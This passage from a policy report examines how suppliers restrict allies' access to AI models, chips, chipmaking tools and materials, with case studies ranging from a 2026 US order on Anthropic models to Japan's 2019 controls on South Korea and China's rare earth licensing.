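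The European Union also lost access to Mythos. Anthropic had offered it access in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The agreement with Anthropic did little to protect the EU's access once the US government objected. For this reason, the University of Surrey later advised countries to negotiate guarantees of access between governments, although governments can break those guarantees too.

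The G7 leaders met in France from 15 to 17 June. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that some delegates proposed, mainly to Lutnick over dinner, that the United States exempt "trusted partners", which could have been countries or companies. President Macron of France expected progress within weeks. Nine days later Lutnick exempted trusted partners, but only American ones. Four days after that he lifted the controls for everyone, so no ally got Fable 5 back before any other country.

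Allied politicians drew different lessons from the order. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, treated the shutdown as a result of "overreliance on certain models". France's prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that France could not depend on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access, and he announced a French AI tool for the civil service. Bergen and Nussbaum's *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* reported that Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, thought the order showed that the American government saw Europe "as an enemy".

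Geese's reading goes too far. Lutnick's letter concerned Chinese and Russian intelligence, the order covered Anthropic's own staff, and it ended when Anthropic, not Europe, made concessions. American customers also lost the models. The order is better described as indifferent to allies than hostile to them. But by the end of the first weekend the indifference was deliberate, since officials reportedly knew how the order was affecting Britain and still refused an exception.

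The practical harm was probably modest. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, but both models had been out for only three days, and no European bank yet had access to Mythos. Anthropic's older models kept working. Any company that had rebuilt its products around Fable 5 in those three days would have been hurt more, but there cannot have been many. The same order a year after release would be far more disruptive.

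Unequal access has continued without an export control. In September 2026 Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, without first giving it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, and the EU's cybersecurity agency also lacked access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic may have made this choice itself, or the government may have encouraged it.

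### Stopping a service and stopping a shipment

The June order was formally a licence requirement, the second step on the scale of restrictions. In practice, foreign users lost access to everything it covered within hours, much as if the government had refused them all. Nvidia similarly stopped more than the November rule required. The difference is that Nvidia could have sorted its customers by shipping address.

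Users of Fable 5 lost all access to the model for 18 days. If the 12 June order had instead stopped Nvidia from supplying AI chips to France, French data centres could have kept using the chips they already had, because an H100 does not need Nvidia's permission each time it runs. France would have missed only the deliveries due in those 18 days. The world's stock of AI computing power has recently grown by about 6% every 18 days, so if France normally kept pace, it would have ended the period about 6% short and caught up when the delayed chips arrived.

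A much longer stop would narrow the difference. After a year without deliveries, France would have less than a third of the computing power it would otherwise have had, even if every existing chip still worked. Chip controls therefore give a supplier little leverage in a two-week dispute, but a great deal if the dispute lasts for years.

Chip controls can also be more selective. Each server has a serial number, a buyer and a destination, so a government can block a shipment to Paris and still allow one to Rome. The order hurt American customers immediately because Anthropic's customers shared one service and the company could not separate Americans from foreigners at short notice. That gave both sides a reason to settle quickly. A ban on chip shipments to a single ally would hurt few American users, so it might last longer.

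Legally, however, an ally would find a letter to Nvidia harder to challenge than the letter to Anthropic. Sending a server to France is undoubtedly an export, so the main objection to the Anthropic letter would not apply. The Nvidia letter would still need a lawful ground, and the risk from Chinese military intelligence would be as poor a reason for stopping shipments to the French weather service as it was for cutting off Toronto.

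A French company that rents H100s from an American cloud provider could lose access to them as quickly as it lost Fable 5 if the provider were ordered to close its account, even if the chips were in a data centre outside Paris. Such an order would raise the same legal doubts as the June letter, but those doubts did not prevent the loss of Fable 5. Buyers in Southeast Asia and Brazil who cannot get their own licences may end up renting plenty of computing power, which Washington can interrupt faster than computing power they own.

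Owning the chips is only partial protection, because running a model also requires its weights. On 13 June, a data centre in Lyon full of H100s could have run any model whose weights its owner had already downloaded, but not Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic does not give to customers.

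## US controls on allied chipmakers that need American tools

South Korean and Taiwanese companies make most of the memory and processors in AI servers, largely with American machines. The US government lets toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research supply these companies' factories in South Korea and Taiwan. It restricts the chipmakers' factories in China and some of their sales to Chinese customers. Taiwan is a US partner rather than an ally like South Korea, although US law treats it much like a major non-NATO ally for arms sales.

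### From standing permission to yearly licences

In October 2022 the United States restricted shipments of American tools to advanced chip factories in China, including foreign-owned ones. SK Hynix had agreed in 2020 to buy Intel's memory factory in Dalian, China, for $9 billion and had taken control shortly before the restrictions began, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

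BIS first gave the foreign owners temporary waivers. In October 2023 it expanded its existing programme for validated end users, buyers it approves in advance, so that Samsung and SK Hynix could receive most American goods, software and technology without a licence for each shipment. South Korea's presidential office announced the decision and said it resolved the chip industry's biggest trade problem. TSMC received the same approval for its Nanjing factory in 2024.

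The problem returned on 29 August 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced it was closing what it called a "loophole". It argued that no American-owned chip factory in China had this privilege, so the change would put the foreign companies on a par with their competitors. This argument is weak because American companies had few comparable factories there, and Intel had just sold one of them to SK Hynix.

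The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed three Korean-owned factories from the validated end-user list, effective 31 December. One of them, in Dalian, was still listed under Intel's name. The published rule did not mention TSMC, which disclosed that it had received a separate notice.

South Korea's industry ministry said it had told Washington that stable production at these factories mattered to the global chip supply. Taiwan's economy ministry said the change would make operations in Nanjing less predictable but would not harm the island's competitiveness. Neither government got the old status back. On 30 December, one day before the old permission expired, The Standard reported in *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* that the United States had approved tool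 shipments to the two companies for 2026. TSMC announced its own yearly licence on 1 January and said it "ensures uninterrupted fab operations", according to a Reuters report reposted by LexisNexis.

### What a yearly licence allows

Samsung and SK Hynix depend much more on their factories in China than TSMC does on its Nanjing factory. Particle.news' *U.S. Pulls Chip-Tool Waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix in China* gives the share for Samsung's factory in Xi'an. The other shares are widely repeated estimates, some several years old.

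| Factory | Product | Share of the company's output (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | 35–40% of its NAND |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | 40% of its DRAM |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | 20% of its NAND |
| TSMC, Nanjing | Older types of processor | 3% of its total capacity |

NAND memory keeps data when the power is off, and data centres use it for storage. DRAM is a computer's working memory. SK Hynix also uses DRAM in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it makes HBM in South Korea, so the limits on its Wuxi plant have little direct effect on the supply of AI servers.

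AsiaOne reported that the yearly licences let suppliers ship certain equipment and technology up to set quantities. BIS said in 2025 that it intended to license what the factories needed to keep operating, but not equipment to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. SK Hynix should therefore be able to replace a worn-out etching machine in Dalian, but would probably be refused ten more machines to increase output, or a better model to make a newer generation of memory.

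A ban on upgrades costs a memory factory more every year. Manufacturers make NAND cheaper by stacking more layers of memory cells on each piece of silicon, and taller stacks need better machines. If the Xi'an factory has to keep making the same generation while competitors move on, its costs per unit of storage will end up higher than theirs. An industry expert quoted by 권 (2026), in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민[종합]* said that the factories in China don't make the most advanced products but do make a lot, and that the companies have to keep upgrading the equipment to cut costs. The expert also thought this was a poor time to sell a Chinese business, since buyers know about the restrictions and would offer less.

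The companies must also reapply for their licences every year. On 9 December 2026, 권 reported that the United States had not yet issued the licences for 2027. The previous year's licences came at the end of December, so this does not suggest a refusal. But companies normally order chipmaking machines many months ahead, which is hard to do with a licence that expires at the end of each year.

The Korean companies went from almost no restrictions to a licence requirement combined with a quota. There is no public report that any of the four factories had to stop production as a result.

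### An investment that did not buy a licence

In 2026 SK Hynix sought permission to expand in Dalian, China. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, and wanted to fund part of the cost by producing more in China. To do so, it needed American machines to fill empty clean-room space in Dalian.

AsiaOne's account of the negotiations, based on unnamed sources, shows how the US Commerce Department effectively turned down Solidigm, an ally's company, without formally denying it a licence. Solidigm's executives met department officials nearly ten times from late August. At the first meeting, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, seemed excited about the investment. The company and the department then wrote several versions of the applications together. In late October, Kessler still maintained that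 the United States did not want to send more tools to China for upgrades or expansion. Solidigm also needed the Treasury to waive restrictions on American investment in China, and the Treasury wanted to see what the Commerce Department would do first.

On 4 December, two people familiar with the matter said that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). The licences had still not been granted. A spokesperson for New York's governor confirmed the decision and blamed the Trump administration for not clearing a path. A weakening market was also a reason, since NAND prices had fallen in November and the research firm TrendForce expected a glut in 2027. Solidigm said only that it was considering locations around the world and had not made a decision.

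The UAE's promises to invest in American data centres helped it get chips for its own territory. SK Hynix offered a large factory in the United States but did not get the tools it wanted for China, even though South Korea is a US treaty ally and the UAE is not. This suggests that investment can more easily win an exception for a partner's own territory than for a factory in China.

However, the United States was not uniformly strict about China in 2026, as it had been willing since January to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies. Officials may worry more about tools than chips because a machine can produce for decades, and China could one day seize a foreign-owned factory. That worry is reasonable, but if Samsung and SK Hynix fall behind in China, some of their customers will probably turn to Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese memory maker that already competes with them.

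### Which allies BIS exempted in December 2024

The controls on tools also cover companies that sell chipmaking machines. On 2 December 2024, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more kinds of foreign-made chipmaking equipment going to China. It exempted shipments from 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and most of the EU, but not those from South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Singapore or Malaysia.

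A South Korean company needs US government permission to sell a controlled etching machine to a Chinese chipmaker, in addition to whatever the South Korean government requires. A Japanese company selling the same kind of machine needs permission only from the Japanese government.

Officially, the 33 countries were exempt because their controls were comparable to the American ones. Japan and the Netherlands had both introduced their own licensing of advanced tools in 2023, but the condition cannot have been demanding for countries such as Iceland and Croatia, which hardly make such machines. South Korea had no equivalent controls at the time.

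Formal alliances explain little about which countries BIS exempted. The exemption covered neutral Switzerland but left out two allies, South Korea and Israel. BIS may have left out Singapore, Malaysia and Israel partly because American toolmakers have factories there. If Malaysia had been exempt, Lam Research might have been able to use its factory there to supply Chinese customers with machines that it could not send from California.

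The December 2024 rules also controlled HBM for the first time, using a measure called memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimetres

A stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) needs a licence for China if its bandwidth density is above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, moves up to about 819 gigabytes per second and covers roughly 120 square millimetres, so its density is nearly 7. BIS set the threshold low enough to cover all the HBM then in production.

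South Korea had no exemption from this control either. Samsung was more exposed than SK Hynix because it was selling HBM to Chinese customers, while SK Hynix sold most of its output to Nvidia. In this case the American rules do affect goods leaving South Korea, but only those going to China or another restricted destination. Samsung and SK Hynix can still send HBM to TSMC in Taiwan.

The November 2026 rule affects work inside South Korea a little more. It narrowed a fast track that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies used for orders from chip designers in third countries (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from ordering advanced chips through shell companies abroad. A Korean factory may lose time or an order under the rule, but it can still buy all the American machines it needs.

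### A bill to make allied toolmakers match US controls

Members of Congress have long complained that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their Dutch and Japanese competitors. Servicing is the clearest example. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service their machines in advanced Chinese factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron can service theirs, even models they could no longer sell there. The machines need regular maintenance and parts, so a ban on servicing could hurt a Chinese factory sooner than a ban on new sales.

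The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would remove this difference. Republican Congressman Michael Baumgartner introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026. AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026) lists 19 Republican and 9 Democratic co-sponsors and records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. The Senate version also had sponsors from both parties. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim Ricketts Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, one sponsor complained that the status quo "puts American companies last", a commercial argument as much as a security one.

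As introduced, the bill gave the government 60 days to identify the equipment and factories it would cover. The Commerce Department would then have 150 days to negotiate matching controls with the Netherlands and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. If their governments did not agree in that time, the United States could extend its own restrictions to the allied companies. It could do this because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego. This would in effect undo the December 2024 exemption for the Netherlands and Japan.

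IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the Dutch government had promised to do "everything in their power" to stop the MATCH Act. The government holds that the Netherlands should decide for itself what Dutch companies may sell to China, which accounted for about a fifth of ASML's revenue. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. The MATCH Act would not give the Dutch the veto that every member had under CoCom.

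Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027. But the scandal over Nvidia and Megaspeed had made lawmakers more willing to act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). On 8 December Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the MATCH Act. The Dutch trade minister was due to begin talks in Washington the next day.

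The MATCH Act was not yet law on 9 December. The House could vote on the defence bill that week, and the bill would then need the Senate's approval and the president's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act's chances are much better than they were in April, although lawmakers can still change it.

South Korea's chipmakers did better than the Dutch. 홍 (2026) explained in *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외* that the defence bill exempts factories that already exist when it becomes law if the owner's headquarters and ultimate parent are outside China and other countries of concern. The Korean-owned factories in Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian should qualify, as should TSMC's in Nanjing, but a new Samsung factory in China would not. The exemption does not replace the yearly licences. If the 2027 licences arrive late, SK Hynix could still buy a Dutch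 machine for Wuxi with the Dutch government's permission, but not the American machines it has to work alongside.

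## What Japan, Taiwan, the Netherlands and China have done as suppliers

Suppliers other than the United States have also restricted friendly customers. In 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of three materials that South Korean chipmakers needed, and it kept the controls for nearly four years. Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa in September 2025 but suspended them within two days. China has required licences for several rare earths since April 2025, and for about four weeks that autumn it stopped exports of simple chips that foreign carmakers needed. The Netherlands and Japan license exports of chipmaking machines but have apparently not refused any buyer in a friendly country. None of these governments is known to have kept advanced AI chips from a friendly state, though each controls less of the supply than Washington does.

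### Japan's dispute with South Korea

Japan and South Korea have no defence treaty with each other, so South Korea is Japan's partner rather than its ally. In late 2018 South Korea's Supreme Court ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans whom they had forced to work during the Second World War. Japan held that a 1965 treaty had settled all such claims.

On 1 July 2019 Japan's trade ministry announced stricter licensing, from 4 July, for exports of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide to South Korea. Chipmakers use hydrogen fluoride to etch and clean silicon wafers. Photoresist is a light-sensitive coating used in lithography to print circuit patterns, and fluorinated polyimide goes mainly into displays. Japanese exporters had been able to cover many shipments with one bulk licence, but now they had to apply for each contract, and the ministry could refuse. On 2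 August the government also decided to remove South Korea from its list of trusted destinations, with effect from 28 August, according to the accounting firm EY (2019).

The ministry said it had found "inappropriate cases" in South Korea's handling of such goods. Hydrogen fluoride is also used to make chemical weapons, so the concern had some basis. But according to the news agency BSS, the ministry also complained that "relations of trust" between the two countries had been "significantly harmed". That complaint suggests its concerns went beyond the handling of chemicals. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, noted that the press mostly saw the controls as retaliation for the court rulings.

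Estimates of South Korea's dependence on Japan vary. In 2018, Japan supplied 88% of South Korea's photoresist imports, 32% of its hydrogen fluoride and 21% of its fluorinated polyimide, according to Makioka and Zhang's customs data. Korean trade association figures in Wccftech's *Semiconductor Raw Material Import Critical For South Korean Industry* put Japan's share in early 2019 at 91.9% for photoresist and 43.9% for hydrogen fluoride.

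Both sets of figures combine very different grades. The controls on photoresist applied mainly to the kind used for extreme ultraviolet lithography, and covered less than 1% of the customs category by quantity. That kind costs about $3,500 to $4,400 per kilogram, while the photoresist that South Korea bought from Japan in 2018 cost about $150 per kilogram on average. The 88% share therefore overstates South Korea's exposure, except in its most advanced factories. The hydrogen fluoride figures understate its exposure, because chipmakers relied on Japan for the purest grades, although China sold South Korea twice as much hydrogen fluoride as Japan did.

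South Korean companies then had to wait to see how the ministry would use its new power. Japan announced the first permit on 8 August, five weeks after the controls began. Taipei Times (2019) interpreted the unusual announcement as an attempt to show that there was no ban. Kim (2019), in *Japan OKs 1st shipment of hydrogen fluoride to S. Korea*, reports that Japan did not approve the first shipment of hydrogen fluoride until the end of August, and that the buyer was reportedly Samsung. On the scale from threat to refusal, this was a licence requirement, which for hydrogen fluoride became a delay of about eight weeks.

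### What the controls did to trade and production

Japan exported 479 tonnes of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea in July 2019, 83.7% less than in June, The Japan Times (2019) reported. A single month proves little, since buyers may have stocked up in advance. Makioka and Zhang used a longer period and a comparison group. They measured how Japanese exports of each material to South Korea changed, and compared this with exports to other countries and exports of similar products. For hydrogen fluoride in the third quarter of 2019, the difference in natural logarithms was −3.440, which converts to a percentage as follows:

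e^(−3.440) − 1 ≈ −0.968

Exports were about 96.8% lower than the comparison predicted. To check whether chance could explain the gap, Makioka and Zhang repeated the calculation 1,000 times, each time pretending that the controls had applied to another product or country. The actual fall was outside the middle 90% of those results. Exports were still well below the expected level in 2021.

Yet South Korea's total imports of hydrogen fluoride hardly changed. Purchases from Taiwan and the United States rose, and South Korean producers probably supplied some of the rest. Japan's sales of chip-grade hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell from $66.9 million in 2018 to $36.3 million in 2019 and $9.4 million in 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Due to the semiconductor boom... Japan's hydrofluoric acid imports increased again*. Sales recovered a little in 2021, but Japan's share was still only 13.6%.

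Japanese exports of the other two materials showed no clear fall, presumably because the controls covered so little of each category. But South Korea's imports of photoresist from Belgium were about ten times as high in the third quarter of 2019 as Makioka and Zhang would have expected. Most of the increase came from a higher price per kilogram rather than a larger quantity, which suggests that South Korean companies had started buying the expensive controlled kind from Belgium. Samsung reportedly got round the Japanese control partly by buying from a joint venture in Belgium between a Belgian research institute and JSR, a Japanese company.

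In December 2019 Japan's trade ministry again allowed three-year bulk licences for some photoresist sales. South Korea's photoresist imports from Japan fell by 10.2% that year but reached $367 million in 2021, 11.9% more than in 2020, according to Asia Economy. The controls did lasting damage to Japan's hydrogen fluoride exporters but little to its photoresist makers, whose product was harder to replace.

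The effect on production is much less certain. South Korea exported fewer chips in the last quarter of 2019, but the market for memory chips was weak everywhere, and Makioka and Zhang called their evidence inconclusive. They also estimated that South Korea's imports of chipmaking machines fell by 98.6% from the Netherlands and 97.4% from Germany in the third quarter. They suggested that South Korean chipmakers put off buying machines because they could not be sure of getting the chemicals. That may be part of the reason, but a slump in memory is also a good reason to postpone a purchase, and a few very expensive machines can greatly change a quarter's figures. No South Korean chip factory is known to have stopped for lack of the three materials.

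The dispute spread to other trade and to defence. South Korea took Japan off its own list of trusted destinations, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) and announced that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence, although it suspended that decision in November 2019. Japan's share of all South Korean imports fell below 10% in 2019 for the first time since records began in 1965. Kim's *The Paradox of Japan's Export Restrictions* cites a South Korean business group's finding that the change had affected other industries more than materials and components. A consumer boycott of Japanese goods probably contributed.

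Relations improved in March 2023, when South Korea's government proposed to compensate the forced labourers through a Korean foundation. About ten days later, Japan agreed to lift the controls on the three materials and South Korea agreed to withdraw its WTO complaint, as Asia Economy's *Japan Unlocks Three Key Semiconductor Materials* reported. Japan put South Korea back on its trusted list that July. The labour dispute was very likely the main reason for the controls, since they began soon after the court rulings and ended almost as soon as Seoul proposed the compensation plan. The ministry could point instead to the two countries' talks on export controls, which had lapsed before 2019 and had since resumed.

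Economists could work this out from the monthly figures that customs offices publish for each material and country, but they can't do the same for deliveries of AI chips.

### Taiwan's two-day threat to South Africa

South Africa has recognised Beijing rather than Taipei since 1998, but Taiwan still has a representative office there that works much like an embassy. South Africa wanted to downgrade the office and move it from the capital, Pretoria, to Johannesburg. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan's trade regulator responded by announcing that most chips sold to South Africa would need its approval. Bloomberg's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) described this as the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country close to China.

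Taiwan's proposed controls on exports to South Africa covered 47 products, including ordinary parts such as diodes, according to Global Sanctions' *Taiwan pauses proposed South Africa export controls* (2025). Two days later, the economy ministry said it had "decided to suspend the release of this announcement". Taiwan's foreign ministry linked the suspension to a South African request for talks, BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025) reported. African Business' *Taiwan hits South Africa with chip export controls* (2025) gave another reported reason, that political interference might damage confidence in TSMC.

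Taiwan's restrictions on South Africa were due to start only in late November, according to Crest Africa's *Taiwan Halts Planned Semiconductor Export Restrictions on South Africa*. Bloomberg and African Business both wrote as though the restrictions had been in force, but the ministry's odd wording fits Crest Africa's account better. If that account is right, Taiwan only threatened restrictions and probably never held up a shipment.

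The dispute continued after the threat. In October 2026 South African members of parliament backed moving the office to Johannesburg, according to The Rio Times' *SA MPs Back Taiwan Office Move on 14 October* (2026). Taiwan has not given up the idea of chip controls. Its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said in November 2025 that they were "among the options under assessment" if other countries harmed Taiwan's interests, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

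Taiwan could do far more harm by restricting AI chips than diodes, because TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. So far, its only plans to restrict them have been in support of American policy. In June 2026 officials were considering controls on AI chip sales to all customers in China, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). In November, Chuang's *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (2026) reported that the economy ministry planned to align Taiwan's rules with the American foreign direct product rule under a trade agreement with the United States.

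A company shipping servers from Taiwan might then need permission from both governments. The plan is aimed at China and other restricted destinations, but Washington extended its own licence requirement to five more countries less than two weeks after Chuang's article. Taiwan will have to decide whether to cover those countries too, and it has reasons to stay on good terms with Southeast Asia.

### Dutch and Japanese licences for chipmaking machines

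The Netherlands and Japan introduced new controls on chipmaking machines in 2023, after months of American pressure. Neither government named China, but both plainly meant to keep advanced machines out of Chinese factories.

Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list on 23 July 2023. Exporters need an individual licence for most destinations but can use simpler procedures for 42 friendly countries and regions, including South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea had returned to Japan's trusted list two days earlier.

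The Dutch rule, in force since 1 September 2023, requires a licence to export certain machines anywhere outside the European Union. It first covered ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet lithography machines and some equipment that deposits thin layers of material. The government added two older lithography models in September 2024 and some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines already needed a licence, and the Dutch government has never allowed one to be shipped to China.

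The Dutch licence requirement covers more countries than the American one on AI chips. ASML needs permission to supply a machine to TSMC in Taiwan or Intel in the United States, whereas Nvidia needs none to send chips to a Japanese company in Japan. But the Dutch requirement has hardly affected buyers in friendly countries. ASML has kept selling its best machines to TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, and no refusal of such a buyer seems to have become public. The known refusals concern China. In January 2024, for example, ASML disclosed that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

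A company from an allied country can still face obstacles in equipping a factory in China. Reuters reported in November 2021 that SK Hynix wanted to install an extreme ultraviolet machine in its memory factory in Wuxi, but American officials objected to sending such a machine to China. The objection was to the location, since SK Hynix could install the same kind of machine in South Korea.

### China's rare earths

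In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China started requiring licences for exports of seven of the 17 rare earth metals. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help the strong magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles keep working at high temperatures. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

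The licence requirement applied to exports to every country, not just the United States. China's only defence treaty is with North Korea, so most of the affected customers were at best its partners. In June 2025 the European association of car-parts makers said that Chinese officials had approved only about a quarter of the hundreds of applications made since April, and that some factories had stopped production. Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car in Japan, reportedly because parts containing rare earths had not arrived. Chinese officials later promised faster approvals for some European companies, but shortages had already affected companies with no part in the tariff dispute.

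In October 2025 China put export controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with chips made with American technology. Officials were to review license applications case by case if the materials were for making advanced processors or memory. That could have affected TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, and through them nearly every buyer of AI chips.

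China suspended these later controls for a year after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. The suspension now runs to 10 January 2027, while the April 2025 licence requirement remains in force, according to Global Rift. The current relief for European and Asian chipmakers depends on a deal between the United States and China that either government could end without consulting them.

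### Nexperia's chips

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It mass-produces cheap, simple parts, such as the transistors and diodes that switch currents in cars. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia because it feared Wingtech would move production and know-how out of Europe. On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese operation from exporting.

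The ban hurt carmakers because Nexperia sent about 70% of its chips to China for packaging, the last stage of production, including chips whose silicon it had made in Europe. Carmakers could not quickly switch suppliers because they have to test and approve each part. Honda stopped a factory in Mexico and cut production elsewhere in North America, while German companies warned of stoppages.

On 1 November, two days after the Trump–Xi meeting, China said it would exempt some exports from the ban. The Dutch government suspended its own order on 19 November. But supply remained unreliable because Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending silicon wafers to the Chinese factory during the dispute. China's ban was a response to a Dutch decision, but it also hurt Honda, a Japanese company.

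### Huawei's AI chips abroad

China does not seem to be withholding AI chips from foreign buyers. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend line, has been trying to sell them abroad in a campaign that Beijing supports. It began selling foreign customers computing power from its new Ascend 950 chips on 30 November 2026, two months after the service started in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

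Selling the chips themselves has gone more slowly. In the summer of 2026, Huawei offered to build data centres in Egypt with 2,008 Ascend chips, whose combined computing power equalled that of a few hundred of Nvidia's best chips. Pixel Magazine's *Huawei disputa centros de dados de IA no Egipto e agita Washington* (2026) reported that the deal would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips for AI data centres, after more than a year of failed attempts in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

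The State Department began assembling a bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft to rival Huawei's for Egypt's AI data centres, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). The American government was hurrying to arrange a sale to an ally, although its own licence requirement had made such sales harder since 2023. President Xi visited Cairo in early September, but the big technology deal went to the American side, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026).

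Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's older Ascend 910C for a national AI project worth about $494 million, but had signed nothing by early September. The Trump administration had warned in 2025 that using this chip anywhere could violate American export rules (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). By December Malaysia was preparing two systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese (The Star, 2026, *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China*). Huawei also reportedly planned to launch its AI chips in South Korea in the last quarter of the year (Chen, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge*). In June it was considering deploying them in Latin America as well (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

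Foreign buyers are more likely to face a shortage of chips than a refusal by the Chinese government to let them buy. Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers at home, and it recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 of them in one data centre in Inner Mongolia, about 80 times as many chips as Huawei offered Egypt. If Chinese customers had to wait while Huawei shipped large numbers abroad, the government might object.

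In October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of AI technology, but apparently not sales of finished chips. The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's control list and ban exports of 14 of them outright, and officials said it was not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) lists design methods for some AI and memory chips, and AI models with at least 2 trillion parameters, among the technologies that would be restricted. Under the proposal, a Malaysian company could still buy an Ascend server, but it might need Chinese permission to obtain the know-how to design a similar chip.

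The draft exempts models that people use through apps, websites or other remote connections, and offers simpler licensing to Chinese companies that run computing centres abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggested that Chinese developers could therefore keep expanding overseas. The exemption for remote use is nearly the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which stopped foreigners from using two Anthropic models remotely. But China might tighten its policy later. AsiaOne also cited a July Reuters report that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

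### How the cases compare

| Supplier and goods | Motive | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: three materials for South Korea | Mainly the wartime labour dispute | July 2019 to March 2023 | Hydrogen fluoride exports collapsed; South Korea found other suppliers |
| Taiwan: 47 chip products for South Africa | Status of Taiwan's office | Suspended after two days | Talks, but no settlement |
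| Netherlands and Japan: chipmaking machines | Keeping advanced machines from China | Since 2023 | No known refusal of a buyer in a friendly country |
| China: seven rare earths for all countries | Response to American tariffs | Since April 2025 | Stoppages at foreign factories |
| China: Nexperia's chips | Response to Dutch intervention | About four weeks before exemptions | Carmakers cut production |
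| China: Huawei's AI chips | No government restriction found | None | Few sales abroad, mainly for lack of chips |

Japan and Taiwan each restricted exports to a country they were in dispute with, so that country could hope to end the restriction by conceding or offering a compromise, as South Korea eventually did. A German parts maker waiting for dysprosium in 2025 had no such option, because China's dispute was with the United States.

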